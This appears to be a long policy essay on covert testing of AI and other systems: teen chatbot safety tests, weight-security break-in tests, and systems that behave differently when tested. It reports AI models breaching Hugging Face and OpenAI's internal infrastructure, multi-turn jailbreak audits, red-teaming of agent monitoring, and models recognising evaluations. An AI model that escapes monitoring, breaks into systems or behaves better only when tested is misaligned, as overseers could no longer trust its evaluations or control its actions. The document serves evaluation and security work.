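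According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active. The company told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many were in each group, which greatly affects how strong its evidence is. Twelve valid tests without an alert would show, with 95% confidence, that such conversations trigger alerts at most about 22% of the time. With four valid tests, the limit would be 53%.

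The Institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history of sensitive topics rather than on how serious a message is. This may be true, but the Institute's evidence doesn't establish it. The account that produced alerts after the launch had a longer history than the new ones, but it was also on a paid plan, and its link to the parent may have had time to become active. The timing also fits this conclusion poorly. The first of those alerts came from testing on 28 August, in a round that began on 25 August, so alerts could require weeks of history only if testers had used the account before that round.

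The Institute could cheaply run a cleaner test by linking a new set of accounts, waiting a day, and then using the same four scripts on free and paid plans. It could first use half the accounts for a few weeks of ordinary homework, which would show whether a teenager with a long but untroubled history gets any more protection than a new user.

OpenAI's defence is also partly an admission that parents who link accounts because they are frightened for a child tonight would get no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI's help page did not mention this delay until after the Institute's test. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions that the Family Online Safety Institute had already found delays in enforcing the earlier parental controls when it used a simulated teen account in November 2025.

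In other respects this was the most careful of the teenage tests. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for crisis help, so nobody could change the standard after seeing the answers. The prompts also covered less urgent subjects, so the test could show whether a chatbot offered crisis resources when they weren't needed, which a test made up only of emergencies would miss. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for one.

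The comparison of ChatGPT before and after the launch is less convincing. Among answers to prompts that called for crisis help, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

### Meta's fake teenagers

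In June 2026 WIRED reported on a covert test whose results, unlike the campaigners', were never meant for the public. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises the story. Hundreds of people working for Covalen, a Meta contractor, opened accounts with birth dates that made them appear under 18 and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A single round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, several times as many as the campaigners' tests combined. The project was still active in April 2026.

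WIRED saw a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm, hundreds more with eating disorders, and at least 239 with sex or romance. One persona was a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. Contractors also sent the chatbots pictures of pills and knives and logged the replies.

Meta called this "a responsible, industry-standard practice" for keeping its own products safe and suitable for young users, and said it doesn't train its models on competitors' answers. An internal Covalen document described the results as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance". But one former contractor said colleagues feared they might be generating or preserving child abuse material, and another worried that Meta was quietly taking its rivals' data. Two lawyers who read examples for WIRED thought the material did not amount to illegal obscenity or soliciting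 abuse imagery.

The three rivals had not agreed to the testing, and their terms of service forbid it, though it is unclear how a court would treat those terms. Character.AI said Meta's contractors had broken its terms. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it did not know the purpose of the testing, and that its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with its policies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said a long project using accounts "masquerading as children" falls outside what people usually mean by standard evaluation. She worried that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

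Meta's explanation is plausible as far as it goes, since a company deciding how its chatbot should answer a suicidal child has good reason to look at how others do it. But Meta never told its rivals about the project. If a contractor saw a competitor's chatbot give dangerous advice to an apparent 13-year-old, the obvious way to protect children was to tell the competitor, as the MIT team told the DNA companies. Meta also published no results, so nobody can compare them with Google's assurance about Gemini.

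### Who the testers work for

Meta had the most obvious conflict of interest, but the campaigners have a stake too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate benefits from alarming results because it wants governments to regulate chatbots and asks for donations in the opening pages of *Fake Friend*.

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Consumer Reports notes that Common Sense Media also helped advise OpenAI on the parental controls that the group's Youth AI Safety Institute later tested. In January 2026, Common Sense Media announced that it had partnered with OpenAI on a youth AI safety measure. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses the industry funding and says the Institute has complete editorial independence.

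Its verdict supports that, because a tester trying to please OpenAI would hardly have called ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged the company to keep teenagers off it. Money could still influence less visible choices, such as which company's product to test next.

The best remedy is for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the test. The Center made this fairly easy by printing all 60 of its prompts, though OpenAI can now train its models on them. A tester could avoid that by publishing half the prompts and giving the rest privately to another group. That group would run them on new accounts and publish its own grades.

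### What the companies changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after *Fake Friend* criticised ChatGPT for having none. OpenAI attributed the controls to its work with experts, advocacy groups including Common Sense Media, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, though the timing suggests the report may also have played a part. Outsiders cannot tell how much its tests with three invented teenagers contributed.

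ChatGPT's answers seem to have improved as well. In the Institute's 2026 tests, it did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, whereas a year earlier it had written Bridget a suicide plan. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts. Rerunning the Center's original 60 prompts on new teen accounts would give a better one.

Publicity does not always get a fault fixed, even a specific one. The Wall Street Journal investigated sexualised chatbots on Meta's platforms and showed the company evidence about one character, a schoolgirl. Two months later the character was still available, according to TechSpot. The change easiest to trace to a covert test is a small one. After the Institute sent OpenAI a draft of its findings, OpenAI updated its help page to tell parents about the three-hour wait.

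## Break-in tests without notice and the security of model weights

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's answers, but not how well the company guards its model weights. The chatbot works the same way for users whether the company keeps the weights in a guarded data centre or on a researcher's laptop. It would even work the same way after a theft, since a thief takes a copy and leaves the original running. The only direct test is to try to steal the weights, which is normally a crime unless the owner agrees.

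CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the European Union's financial regulators both avoid this problem by having someone with authority approve the attack and keeping it secret from the staff who have to stop it.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND that also lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model.

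| Security level | Strongest attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Researchers were still building on this scale in 2026. In May, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to turn level 5 into a security standard for AI data centres. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the levels to the know-how behind the models and counted 44 ways to steal it. A break-in test for this know-how would be hard to design, because an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. Weights are much easier to test because they are files, and it is clear whether a tester has copied a file.

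Outsiders can't easily find out where the developers stand on the scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but that he or she expected companies to confine them to data centres. The speaker could only estimate the developers' current position, which is apparently "not publicly stated anywhere". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments legally require developers to secure the systems they control, but it gives outsiders no way to judge OpenAI's own security.

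A company that did claim a level would be claiming that it can stop certain attackers, and a test can refute that more easily than confirm it. If testers with the skills and budget of a criminal gang copy the weights, the company is below level 3, however good its written policies are. If the testers fail, levels 4 and 5 remain untested, because those levels involve foreign intelligence services, which have more people, money and time.

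A company can also drop a security level without changing anything, if attackers improve. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level, partly because AI will make poorly funded attackers more capable. A defence that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang using a 2026 AI model, so a test result goes out of date sooner here than it would for a bank vault.

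### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA may search for weaknesses in federal computer systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". In its SILENTSHIELD programme, a red team imitates a hostile government's hackers for months, then tells the defenders about the test and helps them improve. CISA (2024) describes one of these tests, carried out in 2023 on a large, unnamed civilian agency.

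The team got in through a known flaw that the agency had not fixed. It also tricked an employee into opening a malicious email. It eventually gained control of the agency's main network and reached its most sensitive systems. From there it got into a computer at another federal organisation through a trust relationship between the two networks.

The agency's security centre had still not noticed the team after five months, even though the team had switched to the methods of less skilled attackers in the hope of attracting attention. CISA then told the centre about the intrusion, so five months is only a lower limit on the time to detection.

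Parts of the agency had noticed signs of the break-in, though. Security software caught several of the team's tools, but the staff did not always read its alerts. Some system administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on their machines without the security centre knowing. The testers could see the administrators investigating and moved elsewhere. An auditor with a checklist would have correctly found that the agency owned detection software and employed people to investigate incidents. The covert test showed that the alerts and the administrators' suspicions never reached the people who could have connected them.

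According to CISA, the agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used particular methods, and a new attacker with different methods avoided nearly all their detection. An AI company that tests itself with the same in-house team every year could easily have the same problem. Its detection rate would rise as the defenders learned their colleagues' habits, even if an outsider could still get in as easily as before.

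A fault in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of data out of the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes, 125 times as much. Stealing a large model should therefore be easier to notice than stealing a database of passwords, but only if the company monitors how much data leaves its network.

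The testers spent the last three of the test's eight months working with the defenders. They had left the system's logs intact so that the agency could reconstruct the attack. They withheld the names of the machines and files they had used, so the defenders had to find these themselves. This was harder than it should have been, partly because the agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. The weekly meetings led to measurably faster responses, and the agency later removed over 30% of the accounts that programs use to log in.

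The account covers one agency, and CISA decided what to publish, so readers can't infer from it how often federal agencies fail. It is much better evidence of how a failure happens.

CISA couldn't simply repeat this test on an AI company, because its power to test without notice covers federal systems. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test the agency ran on a critical infrastructure organisation at that organisation's request.

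### How European regulators test banks

The European Union has made break-in tests compulsory for private companies. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires major financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing." The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover the most important banks, the largest insurers and stock exchanges, clearing houses, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. Regulators can excuse a firm if a test isn't justified.

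The method comes from TIBER-EU, a scheme the European Central Bank (ECB) launched in 2018, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is its handbook. For the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) sets the interval between tests at three years or less, though the ECB can change this. The bank hires and pays outside testers, but it can't sign the contract if the regulator's test manager thinks they don't meet the legal requirements.

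The regulator first writes to a single contact at the bank. The bank then forms a control team, a few senior people who manage the test and keep it secret. The bank's management body also knows about the test and approves its scope. The security staff don't know, and neither does anyone else at the bank without a strong reason to know. The European Commission says "testing should be covert" because staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual.

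The control team lists the bank's critical functions and sets at least one "flag" for each system that supports them. A flag is a concrete goal for the testers, such as reaching a certain set of data. A separate outside firm studies who might want to attack the bank and how. The testers use the firm's findings to plan their attack, then carry it out on the bank's live systems.

| Stage | Time allowed |
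|---|---|
| Forming the control team, choosing targets and hiring testers | Up to 6 months |
| Studying likely attackers | About 4 weeks |
| Writing the attack plan | 2–3 weeks |
| Attacking | At least 12 weeks |
| Writing reports and replaying the attack with the defenders | Up to 10 weeks |
| Summarising the results and planning repairs | Up to 8 weeks |

The whole process can easily take more than a year. During the attack, the testers report to the control team and the test manager every week. Some control team members are at the top of the escalation chain for security alarms, so they can keep a worried employee from calling the police about a test. They can also halt the attack at any time if it threatens to damage something.

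Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it, and they write their own report of what they saw. The defenders and testers then go through the attack step by step. The bank's supervisors assess the results and the repair plan.

At the end of the process, the regulator issues an attestation, which certifies only that the bank carried out the test properly. The ECB says a test doesn't end in a pass or a fail. That is probably wise, since a bank that feared failing would have a reason to choose easy targets. But a bank can receive an attestation even if the testers captured every flag. If an AI company announced that it had completed a test of this kind, the public would learn that the test had taken place but not how it went.

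One test every three years would also be too few to estimate a failure rate well, so these tests would mainly be useful for the list of weaknesses they produce. By the calculation used earlier for tests without a failure, if a single attack fails, such attacks could still succeed up to 95% of the time. After three failed attacks over six years, the upper limit would still be 63%.

### What the partly informed bank can hide

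The test is a weaker check on a bank's management than on its defenders, because the management, unlike the defenders, knows about it in advance. The management has up to six months to prepare and proposes the targets, although the test manager has to approve them. Managers who wanted to look good could use that time to have old passwords changed as part of a routine clean-up.

It could also warn the defenders, as the TSA's email warned airport staff. The European rules discourage this by letting the regulator refuse an attestation if somebody breaks the secrecy, but the regulator can do so only if it finds out.

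The testers also work under limits that criminals ignore. They may not bribe or threaten employees, which rules out two obvious ways of stealing a model. The European scheme partly makes up for this with what it calls a leg-up. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them something a real attacker might have obtained with more time or with methods the testers can't use, such as access to the internal network. At an AI company, the control team could simulate a bribed engineer by giving the testers an ordinary engineer's account and seeing how far they get.

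Leg-ups also make better use of a rare and expensive test. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the weights, and then a 50% chance of copying them out unnoticed. The chance of a successful theft is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Without leg-ups, four tests in five would end at the network's edge and reveal nothing about the defences further in. Leg-ups let the testers try all three steps in every test. The testers must then state in their report where they had help, because "the testers copied the weights" means something different if the company let them in.

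### Two arrests in Iowa

A tester also needs permission that the police will accept. On 11 September 2019, local law enforcement arrested Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn while they were testing the security of the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa for Coalfire, a security company. Iowa's state courts had hired Coalfire, and *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says the courts had authorised physical tests at five locations.

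The written permission nearly kept the two men out of jail. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, but their troubles began immediately afterwards, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* reports that they spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges.

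Their client then gave them lukewarm support. Briefly reports that the rules for the test explicitly allowed lock-picking as long as it did no significant damage. But according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*, the state courts said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. Both sides may have been sincere, since a court official could approve a document that mentions lock-picking without imagining that the testers would enter a courthouse that way.

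The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass and then dropped them, as Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* announced on 30 January 2020. The two men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the defendants settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026.

De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that the courts had authorised their work. It confirms only that the defendants paid them $600,000 to drop the lawsuit, though such a large payment suggests the defendants were not sure the arrest was lawful.

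The state had approved a test break-in at a county courthouse, apparently without the county sheriff's agreement. An AI developer could make the same mistake, because its weights may be stored in a cloud company's data centre, with guards who work for somebody else. The developer's approval of a test wouldn't bind the cloud company or the guards. The ECB advises banks to write permission for testing into their contracts with technology suppliers, and an AI developer would need the same clause in its contracts with cloud companies.

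The permission should also name each method in words plain enough for a police officer called out at night to understand, and give a phone number that someone will answer at that hour. Tests involving weights should probably keep the physical break-in separate from the computer attack, because a misunderstanding with an armed guard could hurt far more people than one with a network administrator.

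### Security tests of AI companies so far

Outside assessors have begun to attack AI companies' internal systems with permission. In March 2026, for example, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring. However, METR was looking for ways an AI agent could escape notice, so its results don't show whether an intruder could copy the model weights.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for measuring how well advanced models can hack. A high score shows that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but finding out how easily someone could steal its weights requires a test of the company.

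OpenAI underwent something close to a break-in test by accident. It says that the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were running with reduced safeguards, also compromised parts of its own internal research infrastructure. Nobody had planned this, so the defenders can't have been forewarned. Because the models started on the inside, the incident was more like a bank test with a large leg-up than an attack from outside. It shows that the internal barriers were too weak to stop those models, but not whether an outsider could have got as far.

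### Stealing a file of random numbers

An AI developer's test could follow the European model fairly closely. A regulator would order it, the developer would hire qualified outside testers, and a test manager from the regulator would approve the targets and monitor the attack. The ECB designed its framework so that countries can also use it outside finance, and mentions telecommunications and utilities. Without a law requiring such tests, a developer would have to volunteer. Its board should then order the test, because otherwise the managers responsible for security would be commissioning a test of their own work.

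The control team might consist of a board member, the company's top lawyer and one senior person who hears about every serious security alarm. Whether to include the head of security is harder to decide. If the company's claim about its weights depends on that person's word, it would be better to leave them off the team. But somebody has to be able to stop the staff from shutting down a service with hundreds of millions of users because of a test. Even CISA's no-notice test had a few "trusted agents" who knew about it, which allowed the team to report the unrepaired flaw at once.

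Complete secrecy, like GAO's when it tested the chatbots, is therefore probably too dangerous for a break-in. A regulator that didn't trust the control team could still limit what the team knows. It could choose the date and target, and tell the company only that an attack will come within the next year.

The testers should never take the real weights, because a copy on their computers would be one more for a real thief to steal. The developer could instead make a file of random numbers for them to steal, with the size and format of a real model and a similar name, and store it next to the real weights under the same protection. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, so one more large file shouldn't stand out.

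The dummy file's size matters because the company's best chance of noticing the theft may be the volume of data leaving its network. A small file could leave unnoticed when a real model would have set off an alarm, and the testers would then report a weakness that didn't exist. If the testers instead stopped as soon as they could open the file, they could miss a real weakness, because they wouldn't find out whether anybody notices a terabyte leaving the network.

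The dummy file has a weakness that the harmless DNA fragments did not have. The company under test makes it, so a control team that wanted a good result could guard it better than the real weights. The test manager could check this by choosing a real model at random, placing a short code word beside it, and having the testers try to retrieve the code word. If the testers can reach only one of the two files, the files did not have the same protection.

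The remaining risk is that a real thief attacks during the test. The testers should log everything they do, with times, so that the control team can check each alarm against the log. If an alarm has no matching entry, the control team treats it as a real attack and suspends the test while the defenders respond. CISA's team did this kind of matching during its last three months at the federal agency, separating its own traces from unexplained activity that might have come from a real intruder.

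The defenders should treat every alarm as real, which they will do if they don't know about the test. The control team is more likely to mistake a real attack for part of the test. After eight weeks in which the testers caused every alarm, its members could easily dismiss the ninth week's alarm without checking the log. Somebody outside the control team, such as the test manager, should therefore confirm each match between an alarm and the log.

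After OpenAI's experience, an AI developer has to consider that an unexplained alarm could come from one of its own models, as well as from the hired testers or a thief. Banks have mostly not had to worry about this possibility. The control team would need the models' activity logs as well as the testers', and would have to keep both where the models can't alter them.

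## Volkswagen, and systems that behave differently when tested

An AI company that guarded its dummy file better than its real weights would pass a break-in test it should fail. Volkswagen passed emissions tests in a similar way for years. Its diesel cars contained software that turned the pollution controls fully on during official tests and weakened them on the road. Regulators measured the exhaust of real cars with good instruments but still underestimated how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

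AI test results can mislead in the same way. A developer may submit a special version of its model for testing, or a service may deliver a different model from the one in the published evaluation. A tester can catch either practice by comparing the responses a known evaluator gets with those ordinary customers get. This comparison works much less well when the model recognises a test from the prompt.

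### How the car recognised a test

In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while its wheels follow a published speed profile. The main American test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. All manufacturers face the same test, which makes the results comparable, but they also know exactly what the test looks like.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out Volkswagen's method from the engine computer's software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When the driver started the engine, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that an ordinary start easily fell within them, and the car then began in its clean mode. Newer versions also tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with limits based on known emissions tests. Once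 the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software switched it to its dirtier mode.

Volkswagen's earliest software had no such limits, but later versions had seven sets and then ten. Three of the ten also involved the steering wheel, presumably because nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. If the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software treated the car as not being tested.

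The software treated every trip as a test until something ruled that out. If it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car ran cleanly for a while and nobody noticed. Mistaking a test for an ordinary drive could have exposed the fraud. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the cars used the air conditioning being on as a sign that they weren't being tested.

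Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, one of its exhaust filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

The researchers also searched 926 versions of the engine software and found potential cheating code in 406. An embedded assessor could similarly search an AI company's software for a rule that singles out evaluators' accounts. But nobody can search a model's weights nearly as reliably for a tendency to behave better in tests.

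### Three cars in California

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small university project. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project received $69,387, about a third of the budget they had proposed.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes through Californian cities, highways and hills. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

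The two dirtiest cars passed the official test in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB). One emitted about half the limit and the other a little over a third. The engineers had checked the cars for faults beforehand and found none. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

The report did not name the manufacturers, and it limited its conclusions to those three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two dirtiest as Volkswagens.

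Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating, since hills and traffic also raise emissions. Finding the reason took regulators with the power to demand an explanation. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's results led CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report. The two agencies said that about 482,000 cars in the US were affected and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

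Volkswagen later admitted installing the software in 11 million cars worldwide. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of civil settlements.

### Tests that manufacturers can't predict

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) wrote to tell car makers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle under conditions that might "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation". California sent a similar warning the same day. By 2 November, CARB (2015) had found evidence of a second cheating device, in Volkswagen's larger diesels.

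Volkswagen had little chance to avoid being caught after the warning, because many of the cars were already on the road with the software installed. An AI company that received the same letter could change its service for every user that afternoon. An AI regulator would therefore lose more than a car regulator by announcing what it planned to test.

Europe had known about the gap for longer. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says the Commission had been working on road tests since 2007. New models have had to pass a road test since September 2017, and cars approved under it emit substantially less nitrogen oxide. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) says that countries must also test cars already in use, that independent groups may run their own tests, and that the Commission can withdraw a model's approval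 or impose penalties.

The auditors also warned that under the new system, manufacturers might design cars to be clean only at the speeds and temperatures the road test covers, so they suggested testing outside those ranges too. They also saw that independent groups might find the tests too expensive. Testing a chatbot costs far less, so outsiders can check one more easily.

### A special version for the leaderboard

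In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high position on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned this position with an experimental version tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version, which later ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its announcement, so this was less deceptive than what Volkswagen did, but anyone who looked only at the ranking would have got the wrong impression of the version developers could download.

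A company can also gain an advantage by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Luck alone can produce part of such a gain. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above it, so a standard deviation of 65 points would give a gain of about 100. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that this helped even when the models were identical.

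An outsider can detect the Llama 4 problem by testing the public version under the same conditions. The retest should also remove much of the gain that came from luck, since luck doesn't usually repeat. But it wouldn't show the outsider how many versions the company had tried. LMArena could reveal that by publishing every score.

Companies sometimes have a good reason to test a version of a model that isn't available to users. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities both before and after adding safeguards. Most of the companies they reviewed reported only one of the two tests. Even an honest score from before the safeguards were added doesn't show how often the public product refuses requests.

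### A different model under the same name

Customers usually have no way of knowing which model answered them. A company that runs models for others could substitute a smaller one to save money, or could unintentionally change a model's behaviour by compressing it to run faster. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested for such differences by comparing answers from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta published. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original model.

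*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says a good test should rarely accuse an honest company, rarely miss a dishonest one, and still work when the company tries to defeat it. The last requirement is hard for outsiders to meet. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders normally see only what the user sees, and that methods based on a model's writing style are not very robust.

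A company can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a service that does this for one request in ten, for example, which no single answer would reveal. An honest service can also look suspicious, because a hidden instruction or a setting that makes answers more random will change its output. To distinguish the two cases, the paper's method relies on honest settings shifting all the answers together, while a substitute adds individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any level of randomness. The tests covered 26 honest services, several substitutes, and nearly 144,000 answers.

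These methods generally need a trustworthy copy of the advertised model for comparison. Outsiders don't have the weights for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so researchers have compared the companies' own products with one another.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat websites and APIs of these three companies. The researchers opened new anonymous accounts, turned off memory and sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. On one benchmark of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website.

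The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated copies of the website's hidden instructions. This made the API's answers less consistent, like the website's, but barely narrowed the gap in scores. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API served the same model. Their results are good evidence that an API score may not describe the chatbot people use, but they are not evidence that any company treats evaluators specially.

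The Canadian *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found a larger gap in safety between ChatGPT's API and its app. The auditors had another AI model gradually steer each conversation towards a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the API and 38% of the time against the app. There were 60 attacks on each, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

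The app may have had better safeguards, but it was also running different models. The researchers had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from the model. OpenAI could presumably have settled this by running the same model through both the app and the API. In this case the public product looked safer than the API, so a difference between the tested system and the public one doesn't always make the company look better.

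### The same prompts from two kinds of account

West Virginia's engineers learned so much because they compared the same cars on the road and in the laboratory. A regulator could test a chatbot in a similar way by sending the same prompts from accounts that openly belong to an evaluator and from accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers. The customer accounts would have personas, normal payment methods and no visible connection to the regulator.

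Suppose the tester sends 400 dangerous requests from each kind of account. The model refuses 384 of them (96%) on the evaluator's accounts and 360 (90%) on the ordinary ones. If the company treated both alike, the best estimate of its refusal rate would be the combined figure, 93%. Dividing the gap by the standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move it, gives

z = (0.96 − 0.90) / √(0.93 × 0.07 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.3

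Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 100 prompts on each side, the same percentages would give a z of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. Suppose the advertised model refuses 96% of the requests, but one in ten requests from ordinary accounts goes to a weaker model that refuses 80%. The ordinary accounts' overall refusal rate falls to 94.4%. The tester would need about 2,800 prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

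As with the earlier formula for finding a failure, the result is weaker if the answers aren't independent. Companies often try out a change on a few users first. If all 400 ordinary prompts came from one account that happened to be in such a trial, the tester would mistake the trial's effects for special treatment of evaluators.

Using 20 accounts of each kind, with 20 prompts from each account, largely solves this. But if answers from the same account are even slightly correlated, at 0.05, the variance nearly doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95) and z drops from 3.3 to about 2.4. The result would still be significant, but less convincing.

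Chatbots also give different answers to the same request. Steel and colleagues repeated each attack up to three times, and in 27% of cases it worked on some tries and failed on others. Some of that variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new prompts each time. The tester can measure ordinary variation by randomly splitting the undercover accounts into two groups and comparing their results. If those groups also differ by six points, the original gap is little evidence that the system behaves differently when tested.

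Timing matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many updates happen silently. Steel and colleagues were able to measure the effect of an announced update when Google released a new Gemini Flash model during their audit. The overall result hardly changed, but the results for particular harms changed a lot.

| Attacks on Gemini through the API | Successful on the older model | Successful on the newer model |
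|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 58% | 62% |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A tester who sent cyberbullying prompts from the evaluator's account one week and from ordinary accounts the next could have mistaken this update for fraud. Sending each prompt from both kinds of account at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

Account history is harder to match. An evaluator's account may contain months of strange requests and a new undercover account none, so the company may reasonably treat them differently. The tester should open both kinds of account on the same day, buy the same subscription for each, and hold similar conversations on them before the test starts.

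The company may also suspend some of the undercover accounts before the test ends. Suspensions count in the company's favour, but if the evaluator's accounts stay open, the undercover accounts will have answers to fewer prompts. The tester should report suspensions separately and compare only the prompts that both kinds of account sent.

Even a large, well-measured gap doesn't show the company's motive. Some developers agree to relax their filters for evaluators, which would lead to fewer refusals on the evaluator's accounts. More refusals on those accounts would be more worrying, and would give the regulator good reason to demand records of which model and filters handled each request.

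If the company gives everybody the same inferior model, comparing the two kinds of account will show no difference. To detect this, the tester needs an outside reference, such as published weights or the original answers from the company's own evaluation. Regulators could require developers to keep those answers and the exact prompts and settings, so that a tester can repeat the evaluation on the public product.

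### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Developers now look for this themselves. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. This can happen without anyone at a company writing a rule like Volkswagen's, because models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which describes AI tests, and training may reward good behaviour in situations that resemble those tests.

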